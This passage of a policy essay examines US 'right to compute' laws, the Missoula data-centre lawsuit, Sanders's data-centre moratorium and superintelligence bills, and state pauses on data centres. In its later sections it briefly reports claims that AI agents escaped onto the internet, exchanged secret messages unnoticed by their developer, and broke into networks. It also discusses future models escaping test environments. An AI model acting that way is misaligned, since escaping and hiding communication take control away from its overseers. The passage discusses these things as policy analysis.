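- making sure that the operators of critical infrastructure run by AI have a policy for managing its risks
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending common-law nuisances that physical data centres create

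The list isn't exhaustive. It doesn't mention AI-assisted weapons or loss of control, but a court would very probably accept preventing mass deaths as an interest of the highest order. The Act's preamble cites technology industry leaders' own warnings of high risks to public health and safety. On loss of control, legislators chose a fairly weak safeguard. The bill's amended title shows that they replaced "shutdown capabilities" for AI-run infrastructure with a risk management policy, which the operator does not have to write until after deploying the system.

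The Act also applies only to state and local government. It doesn't affect export controls, and it couldn't block a national compute threshold.

A measure can do more good than harm, satisfying the inequality eM > lB + C, and still fail this test if a milder one would be enough. But the result may depend on how the government describes its aim. In the earlier invented example, a ban prevented half of the expected harm and a targeted rule prevented 30%. The ban fails the test if the aim is to prevent 30%, because the targeted rule achieves that, but only the ban is enough if the aim is to prevent half. Montana's Act doesn't specify how ambitious the aim may be.

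### A home computer and a large facility

Suppose Montana required a licence for powerful gaming cards to stop people from running hacking models at home. Preventing hacking is surely a compelling interest, but the licence would almost certainly fail the test because the state could prosecute hackers instead, almost everyone affected would be innocent, and offenders could rent chips elsewhere.

Suppose the state limited the noise from a 100-megawatt data centre at the nearest house. Preventing nuisances is a compelling interest under the Act, and a noise limit addresses the nuisance directly, so it should pass easily. A ban on the building because of noise would be harder to defend if walls or quieter fans would solve the problem.

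A state cap on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would be the hardest case. It would affect very few people, and its purpose would be serious enough. But the state would have to show that the cap was necessary, even though the largest trial with novices in biology found no clear benefit from AI and the best evidence on hacking comes from simulations. A duty to report such runs would be much more likely to pass the test. People who think the world might not recover from a first catastrophe will see requiring this much proof in advance as a serious defect in the test, while those who expect officials to exaggerate dangers will see it as the test's main strength.

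Arizona protects home computing more simply. The Arizona Legislature's *Prohibition on regulation of using computational power or running node* bars cities and towns from restricting the lawful use of computing power "in a residence". The state previously protected only people who ran blockchain software at home. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2342* records the 2025 votes to extend this protection, 39 to 19 in the House and 17 to 12 in the Senate. The law does not protect companies that want to build data centres.

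That boundary is clear, but it depends on where the chips are, regardless of how many there are. It would protect a hobbyist with 16 H100s in a garage but not a small business with the same chips in a rented office.

### The Missoula lawsuit

In October 2026 the city of Missoula, Montana, broadened its definition of a data centre and stopped data centres from expanding within the city. CubCloud AI, a small local company that provides computing to other businesses, sued on 4 November. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026) reports the company's argument that the city has no compelling interest in blocking it and did not tailor the rule narrowly. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market group from Arizona, represents the company.

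CubCloud has 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data centre in an industrial area near the airport, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026). It wants to add a separate building and says this would cause no noise, smells or other nuisance. Its chief executive, Joshua Rhines, agrees that cities should strictly regulate large data centres, but says treating CubCloud as one is like putting a local grocery in the same category as Walmart (MTPR's *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*, 2026).

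The city attorney, Ryan Sudbury, replies that the Act doesn't entitle data-centre companies to "locate wherever they please". He is probably right in general, since zoning would otherwise be nearly impossible. But the city still has to explain what harm a site of this size would do even with limits on noise, light and pollution. CubCloud seems to have the stronger argument on that point, if its account of its plans is accurate.

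However, floor space would be a poor way for the city to distinguish small facilities from large ones. A room of 850 square feet could in principle hold ten of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which would draw more than a megawatt. Nothing suggests that CubCloud has anything like this, but a rule based on power use or noise would address the city's concerns more directly than one based on floor space.

The lawyers hope to set a precedent that other states will notice. The case is only a month old, so it doesn't yet show how demanding Montana's test will be in practice. A victory for CubCloud might not help the owner of a much larger site, because a judge could decide the case solely on the ground that the city's rule covers too many harmless businesses.

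### Other states and the critics

The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts conservative model laws, offers a version of the Montana text for other states to copy, ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*. In December 2025 the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) predicted that Montana would not be alone for long. Progress since then has been slow:

| State | Proposal | Last reported position |
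|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Act similar to Montana's | Did not become law; sent for further study in 2026 |
| New Hampshire | Constitutional amendment | Failed in the House |
| Ohio | Act similar to Montana's | In a House committee in March 2026 |
| South Carolina | Act similar to Montana's | Introduced, as of spring 2026 |
| Idaho | Similar measure | Failed in committee |

Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records the outcome of the New Hampshire bill, the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* tracks the Ohio bill, and Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US* mentions the failure in Idaho.

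Supporters of a right to compute mainly fear that needing permission to use computing power will become normal. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to compute explained*, imagine a family whose home server is too powerful to run without official approval. They concede that the thresholds in California's SB 1047 were meant only for the largest developers, but think the bill would have made it easier to regulate any amount of computing later. No threshold in force comes near a home server, but Scher and colleagues would set theirs low enough that the worry isn't fanciful.

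Barkley and Chinault want governments to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. This approach works well for fraud, which police can investigate afterwards, but not for the catastrophes that motivate proposals to cap training.

Critics in Montana have a more practical complaint, that the state's Right to Compute Act leaves local officials unsure of their powers. When the company Quantica proposed a 5,000-acre data centre near the town of Broadview, residents asked Yellowstone County to block it. Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, quotes Mark Morse, the chair of the county commission: "We don’t know what we have the power to do." The commissioners have asked legislators to clarify the Act and preserve their ordinary powers over zoning, permits and public health, according to KTVQ's *Yellowstone County commissioners make move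 to gain more control over data centers*. Morse said any change would come too late for Broadview, where construction has begun.

The clause about nuisances was supposed to prevent this problem, but it covers only some of residents' complaints. In common law, a nuisance is roughly an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land or with a right that the public shares. Constant noise can qualify. Higher electricity bills probably don't, although Drew reports in *Montana counties take different approaches to data center regulation* that energy use was among Missoula County's reasons for imposing a one-year halt on data centres in July. A county could argue that affordable electricity is also a compelling interest, but a court might have to decide whether it is. A cautious county may decide not to regulate at all, which is a drawback of the Act even if the courts eventually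 interpret it generously.

### What narrower measures can stop

To apply the least-restrictive-means test properly, a government has to know what the milder measures can do. These measures act at different points, from before training to after an attack.

| Measure | What it can stop | Cost to lawful users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for misuse | Offenders whom police can identify and reach | Almost none | Foreign or anonymous offenders; irreversible harm |
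| Liability for developers and hosts | Careless design and release | Higher prices, more refusals | Damage larger than a company can pay for |
| Safeguards on hosted models | Much casual misuse | Wrongly refused requests | Skilled users; downloaded copies |
| Release to selected users | Misuse by everyone else, for a time | Everyone else has to wait | Theft; a rival's release |
| Know-your-customer checks | Large anonymous rentals | Identification, some privacy | Small jobs, front companies, privately owned chips |
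| Reporting of large training runs | Nothing directly, but gives early notice | Staff time at a few companies | Capable models below the threshold |

Penalties rightly put the burden on the offender, and their effect depends more on the chance of being caught than on the length of the sentence. The Institute for Law & AI therefore thinks that money spent on detection may do more good than harsher punishments. That advice is of limited use against a hacker whose own government protects them.

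Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm without officials having to specify how. A common legal principle puts responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. When a model fails unpredictably, that is probably the developer or the company that built a product on it. When a customer deliberately misuses a model, it may be the customer, but a host that ignored obvious warnings could also have prevented the harm cheaply. Victims have to wait for compensation and prove their case, which is hard for people who can't afford a lawyer. A company also can't pay damages far beyond its total worth, so liability gives it little more reason to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent a harm just large enough to bankrupt it.

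Know-your-customer checks have a longer history in American policy. President Trump ordered a version for cloud companies in January 2021, mainly to stop foreigners from using American servers anonymously. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies and their customers also report the results of safety tests on frontier models. To obey the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, a provider has to check who its large customers are.

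These checks are a cheap way to find somebody who wants to rent thousands of chips under a false name, but they are nearly useless against a lone hacker. Ten H100-hours cost about $20, and a rental that small would fall below any sensible threshold for large customers. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would mean investigating students and small businesses all over the world.

Reporting large training runs places almost no burden on the public, and it is the only measure in the table that can alert a government before a model exists. But its penalties are light. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to LexisNexis' *NY’s New AI Safety Bill & More* (2025). For the smallest company the law covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. A report is also useful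 only if somebody has the power to act on it.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stronger state rules stand. If the original version passed, a state might lose the option of adding these fairly mild requirements and have to choose between penalties and something more drastic.

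### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried release to selected users on a large scale in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything comparable. Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first members, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

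Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical improvement in finding flaws was unclear.

Finding a flaw means noticing a weakness in software, and exploiting it means turning that weakness into a working attack. Defenders mostly need to find flaws. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them, the ability attackers want most, which was a good reason to withhold the model. It's less certain that the members of Glasswing gained much that they couldn't have got from an older model. They did gain something, since a working attack proves that a suspected weakness is real and helps engineers decide what to fix first.

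The selected organisations had the model for about two months before the public got Fable 5. Their advantage over criminals lasts longer if Fable 5's safeguards hold, because criminals must then wait for a downloadable equivalent. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. For a model seven months ahead of trend, the wait would be 11 to 14 months, or until spring 2027, if open-weight developers kept to their usual pace. They may not have, judging by the improvement from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

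Discovering a flaw also protects nobody until the maintainer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Large companies can do this within days or weeks, but a small hospital with old equipment may take years.

The programme did less harm than a limit on compute would have. Nobody had to give up chips, and cancer researchers could carry on as before. Small security firms and volunteer programmers outside the programme had to wait, although some of them protect software that millions of people use. Anthropic also chose who got a powerful tool first, and no public body had to approve the choice. The members included some of the richest companies in the world, so this narrow measure also concentrated power, though only for a few months.

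A cap low enough to prevent Mythos Preview would have kept everyone from getting its hacking ability, at least for a while. It would also have kept the model from finding flaws, some of which skilled people could have gone on exploiting. For hacking, selective release looks like the better measure if the other developers who reach the same level do something similar. But nothing obliged developers such as OpenAI or Moonshot to follow Anthropic's example.

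### The case for acting earlier

People who favour stricter limits reply that all of this happened after a dangerous model existed. By April 2026 Anthropic had files that a spy or dishonest employee might have stolen, and anyone who had them could have run the model without safeguards. Training caps avoid this risk by preventing such a model from being trained.

They also point out that most narrower measures lose their effect once an equally capable model is public. How much this matters depends on the danger. A temporary measure is enough if a year's delay lets companies repair most of the important flaws, but not if a year of preparation would barely reduce the danger, as may be the case with an engineered virus.

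Loss of control calls for different measures, because most of the narrower ones are aimed at people who want to do harm. Better-sealed test environments are a mild remedy for today's models. But if a future model could escape any environment its developer knew how to build, the only effective measure might be not to train it.

In that case a cap on training could pass even Montana's test, because no milder measure would achieve the same end. The disagreement would then be about proof, since neither side can demonstrate whether a model that hasn't been trained yet would be safe or uncontrollable. The least-restrictive-means test puts the burden of proof on the government, which makes sense as a protection against unnecessary rules when mistakes can be corrected. Whether it makes sense here depends on how likely the first mistake is to be too large to correct.

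Reporting and testing duties can narrow this gap somewhat. If developers had to announce large training runs in advance, test the model at intervals and stop if it showed specified dangerous abilities, a government could get evidence before the model was finished. These duties would restrict far less than a general cap, but they would depend on tests that can detect the danger in time and on officials with the authority to stop a run that has already cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars.

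## Applying the tests to a moratorium on AI data centres

Most of the measures discussed so far regulate who may use data centres, or for what, but let companies keep building them. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House on 24 June with 14 other Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both versions went to committee, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

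### What the bill would stop

The bill defines an AI data centre as all the buildings and fixed equipment that one owner or operator has on a site, or on connected sites, if they meet either of two tests. The use test covers sites "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". The power test covers sites with a capacity or peak load "in excess of 20 megawatts" that also either have liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack.

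The bill would ban building or upgrading such sites from the day it became law, including work already under way. Microsoft would have to stop work on its 2.26-gigawatt project in Wisconsin, whatever stage it had reached. Existing data centres could keep running.

The halt would last until Congress passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release
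- workers share in the economic gains, partly through policies that prevent AI from displacing them
- new data centres don't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- new data centres create union jobs and receive no subsidies, and the communities they affect can reject them

One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. "Ensure" is a demanding word, since no law can guarantee that AI will displace nobody. But the conditions are better understood as what the sponsors want in return for lifting the moratorium, because a later Congress could repeal it without meeting any of them.

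The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has all of these laws, so the ban would apply to Britain and Japan as well as China. The ban is far broader than existing chip controls, which are meant to keep the best hardware from particular buyers.

### Sorting the reasons

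The bill's findings list ten warnings and plans from prominent people, none of which concerns hackers, fraudsters or terrorists. Six are mainly about jobs. Jim Farley of Ford, for instance, expects AI to eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. The other four include AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and Mark Zuckerberg's plan for a data centre in Louisiana that would use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

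Misuse comes up briefly elsewhere. The findings quote a concern about propaganda from an open letter. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Ocasio-Cortez mentions sexually explicit deepfakes and surveillance by the immigration agency ICE.

| Kind of reason | Sponsors' examples | Likely effect of a halt to building |
|---|---|---|
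| Misuse | Deepfakes, surveillance, propaganda | Very little at first |
| Loss of control | Hinton's estimate, calls for a pause | Slower growth in training runs |
| Local harm | Electricity bills, environmental damage | None from new sites; no relief from old ones |
| Economic effects | Lost jobs, concentrated wealth | Less capacity to replace workers; richer owners of existing sites |

A halt would do little against misuse because people who misuse AI already have what they need. Anyone with a good gaming card can make deepfakes. A million simultaneous AI hackers would need about 660,000 H100s by the earlier rough estimate, and Colossus 2 alone has more than twice that capacity. The share of misuse prevented (e in the inequality) would start close to zero, though it might rise later if the halt delayed more capable models.

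A moratorium is much better suited to preventing local harm, because it prevents the noise that new data centres would make. However, its ban on upgrades could stop an owner from installing quieter fans or chillers that use less water.

A moratorium would slow the replacement of workers with AI, because companies need computing power to do it, but it would slow medical research too. Scarcity would also benefit whoever already has a data centre. *Data Centers on the Ballot*, written for National Law Review by lawyers who advise the industry, says that operating sites may command higher rents as local limits hold back their competitors. A national moratorium would have the same effect on a larger scale, which conflicts with the bill's aim of spreading AI's wealth.

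The bill's reporting duties also mostly concern local harm and labour. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, with eleven required items, including water use, emissions, noise and wages. None of the items covers which models a site trains or who rents its chips.

### What 20 megawatts can do

By the earlier rule of thumb, 20 megawatts can power about 20,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days. The bill counts a site's whole load, including cooling. If cooling and other overheads add 30%, a site at the limit could power only about 15,000 H100-equivalents, and the same run would take just over six months.

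So the power test is a reasonable way to find sites that could train a large model. Its threshold is also far above the power draw of a gaming computer, which is about a kilowatt or less. The objection that nobody should lose a tool because others misuse it therefore has some force for companies that want to build data centres, but it doesn't apply to gamers, whose computers the test wouldn't cover.

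The weakness of a moratorium is that existing sites are so large. Colossus 2 could finish a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's in about 98 days. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4's release, they are now roughly that size. After another year of growth at that rate, the largest run would take Colossus 2 about 16 months. A halt could therefore begin to hold back the largest runs within a year or so, although a developer could connect several sites or move chips from serving customers to training.

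Better algorithms would continue to improve AI during a halt. At the rate of progress mentioned earlier, they let the same chips do the work of 2.8 times as many after a year. If compute also grows fivefold, the combined factor is about 14. Capability has tended to rise with the logarithm of compute, so algorithms alone would provide about 40% of the yearly gain in capability from both together. This calculation is crude, partly because researchers need chips to find better algorithms, but it suggests that a halt would slow AI considerably without stopping it.

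The loss to users would grow in the same way. If American capacity would have grown to 2.6 times its size in a year, as the world's recently did, a one-year freeze would leave American users with about 62% less compute than they would otherwise have had. As with any shortage, universities and small firms would probably lose compute first.

### Sites that have little to do with AI

The power test doesn't mention AI. El Capitan, the supercomputer that the United States uses to simulate nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts and has liquid cooling, so under the moratorium its owners could not upgrade it or build a similar successor. The same rule could cover large climate-modelling computers and cryptocurrency mines that submerge their hardware in liquid.

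The requirement for dense racks or liquid cooling exempts many conventional data centres. But if it is read literally, a single rack with a 20-kilowatt supply meets it, so one such rack could bring a bank's 60-megawatt site under the moratorium.

The use test has the opposite problem because it gives no number for "at scale", which could mean a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. A university with 300 H100s can't tell from the text whether it may add 50 more. Without the use test, though, a developer could build several 19-megawatt sites in different towns. OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for projects of 20 to 30 megawatts because their giant sites face delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*.

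New York's pause on large data centres shows how to narrow such a definition. MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* lists exemptions for sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. The federal bill has no exemptions. Adding New York's exemptions would exclude the supercomputers from the bill's restrictions with almost no effect on its aims.

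Even with a better definition, a halt would be more restrictive than necessary for dealing with local harm, because towns can limit noise and regulators can make data centres pay for their own grid connections. Supporters have a stronger case on loss of control over AI, where milder measures may fail. But a cap on training runs would address that danger more directly and still let hospitals and weather services build the data centres they need.

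### The case for pausing construction

Supporters see a pause mainly as a way to gain time. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes the aim as giving "democracy a chance to catch up", and Sanders thinks Congress is far behind in understanding AI. The bill would also give companies a strong reason to help pass a law, because they could no longer go on building while Congress argues.

A second argument is that construction is easy to control. Debate Arguments, an unsigned guide for debaters, attributes this view to AI safety supporters, who believe that frontier training physically depends on giant data centres and that halting construction would slow it. The argument is partly right, because inspectors can spot building sites in satellite images, and builders need permits and a grid connection. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend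 on compliance. However, it sets no fine for building despite the moratorium, so its sponsors would probably need to add one.

The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues that the halt should be national. When one town refuses a data centre, the developer can build in a neighbouring one. A project that met opposition in Memphis, for example, moved across the state line. A new site can also raise bills throughout a utility's service area, including in towns that had no vote on it. This is a good argument for federal rules on data centres, but it would support a national electricity tariff just as well as a national halt.

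### The critics

Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* reports two responses to the state's pause. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF, warns that a moratorium would push investment and jobs overseas. Sid Jha, who runs the climate-risk company Arbol, expects data centres to move to more welcoming states. A federal halt would stop companies from building in other states instead. The sponsors' export ban is meant to keep them from moving overseas, since a company can't easily build an AI data centre abroad if nobody may send it American chips. The company could still rent existing sites there, and China could keep building, though more slowly, with Huawei's chips.

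The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, calls a construction moratorium a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that could derail innovation and still leave the disputes over resources unresolved. This is persuasive on electricity, because a halt stops a new data centre from raising bills but doesn't settle who should pay for the grid. The same dispute would resume when the halt ended. The bill tries to avoid this by requiring new laws before the halt can end.

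The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026) compares the movement with the Clamshell Alliance, which in 1977 demanded an immediate and permanent halt to building nuclear plants. The comparison is a useful reminder that stopping a technology has drawbacks. But calling the new campaign a "moral panic" assumes that its fears are unfounded, which is the point in dispute.

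Some critics share the sponsors' wish for more control over AI. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, would rather hold the companies accountable. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls blocking construction a tempting shortcut and argues that the harder task is to build democratic oversight of how AI develops. Sanders could reply that his bill demands such oversight before construction resumes. But the bill leaves nearly all the work to later laws. It doesn't specify who would review AI products or what would make one safe enough to approve.

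Krueger, who wants to replace today's chips with ones that can only run approved models, says a moratorium on data centres "isn't enough". He thinks a pause has to target the chips themselves, and the Colossus 2 figures are evidence for this. A law that lets every existing site carry on training should give little comfort to someone who believes the next large training run could be catastrophic. Krueger's plan would take far more inspection, and people who mainly dislike the noise of data centres have no reason to want it.

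### A bill about the models themselves

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a second bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which targets AI systems directly. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. The pause could not end until a new federal department was running and had rules for reviewing models.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the department's head would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Individuals who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The department could also order a dangerous system off the internet, according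 to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The sponsors' reasons are mainly about loss of control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites the AI systems that broke into other companies' networks. It also says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet and exchanged secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It mentions misuse once, warning that people could use AI to develop biological weapons.

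This bill fits its reasons much better than the moratorium does. It would stop Colossus 2 from training a new frontier model while letting a bank build a data centre. But it would be harder to enforce, because even quite small sites can reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, 2,000 H100s using about 2 megawatts could reach it in 145 days, and a site of that size is much smaller than those satellites reliably find. The threshold would also miss Kimi K2.5, as the EU's does.

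Some of the terms are also too broad. In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Leading models already do this in many kinds of written work, so a court might apply the permanent ban to products on sale today. The ban on modifying advanced systems, taken literally, would also stop a developer from retraining a public model to refuse dangerous requests more often. Congress could fix both problems with better wording.

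Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors in the House, wants Democrats to make it a priority on the first day of the new Congress in January.

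### What states and towns did

States and towns moved faster than Congress:

| Place | Measure | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Halt on sites of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 | Vetoed in April 2026 |
| New York, governor's order | Pause of up to a year on state environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | In force since July |
| New York, legislature's bill | One-year halt with a 20-megawatt threshold, plus permanent rules | Unsigned on 23 November |
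| Texas | Pauses on new grid connections and environmental permits during an audit | Incoming governor plans a longer freeze |
| Towns and counties in 10 states | 41 ballot measures on 3 November | Voters chose limits in 40 |

Maine nearly adopted the first statewide moratorium on data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She still called a moratorium "appropriate" given what large data centres had done to the environment and electricity rates elsewhere. She would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project, at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The legislature let the veto stand, and Mills set up an advisory council instead. By June, the developer of the project she had wanted to exempt had reportedly decided not to go ahead in Jay (LaFlamme, 2026, *Plan for $550M data center in Jay on hold, official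 says*).

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul explained her pause by saying that progress shouldn't bring higher utility bills, depleted water or noise. Tech:NYC, which represents companies including Google and Meta, said a year was far too long, and a plumbers' and pipefitters' union complained of lost jobs (WXXI News, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). The legislature's stricter bill would also set special electricity and water rates for data centres and require them to use 90% renewable energy by 2040 (BTPM, *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation*, 2026). Hochul has until the end of the year to decide on it (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026).

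Texas matters most for the supply of compute, because about a quarter of planned American AI infrastructure is due to be built there. The Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new grid connections and environmental permits in stages while officials audited the industry. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated him in November, takes office on 19 January and wants to freeze all approvals until legislators pass protections, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026) quotes her complaint that data centres are "guzzling up" water and electricity while residents have no say. She has reportedly said she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved.

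Local limits have had little effect on total supply so far. Tom's Hardware reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027.

### What the voters objected to

The November ballot measures give the best evidence of what local opponents want. According to National Law Review, they most commonly capped electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and the recurring concerns were power, size, community input, incentives and the pace of approvals. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard voted for outright bans by 76% and 77% (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

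Interviews and polls suggest the same. In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, said that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities. Keith Durkin, a professor there, said that worries about electric bills and the grid were much the same in cities, suburbs and farming areas (Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026)). Similar issues held up a data-centre bill in Illinois. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) lists energy, water, air and noise among the points still in dispute in early December.

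Krueger argues instead that voters want a pause on AI itself, and cites polls in which most Americans support one. He may be partly right. A town can't regulate AI training, so a resident who fears superintelligence can only vote on limits to data centres' power use, and local measures would be worded the same way whatever the voters' motives. The developer of the Jay project suspected that some of the opposition to it was "fear of AI". In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't help decide between Krueger's explanation and the usual one.

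Neither explanation has much to do with criminals misusing chips. A Kansas measure bans "high-impact data centers" for ten years and defines them as sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A company that cooled its chips with air could stay below that limit and still train any model.
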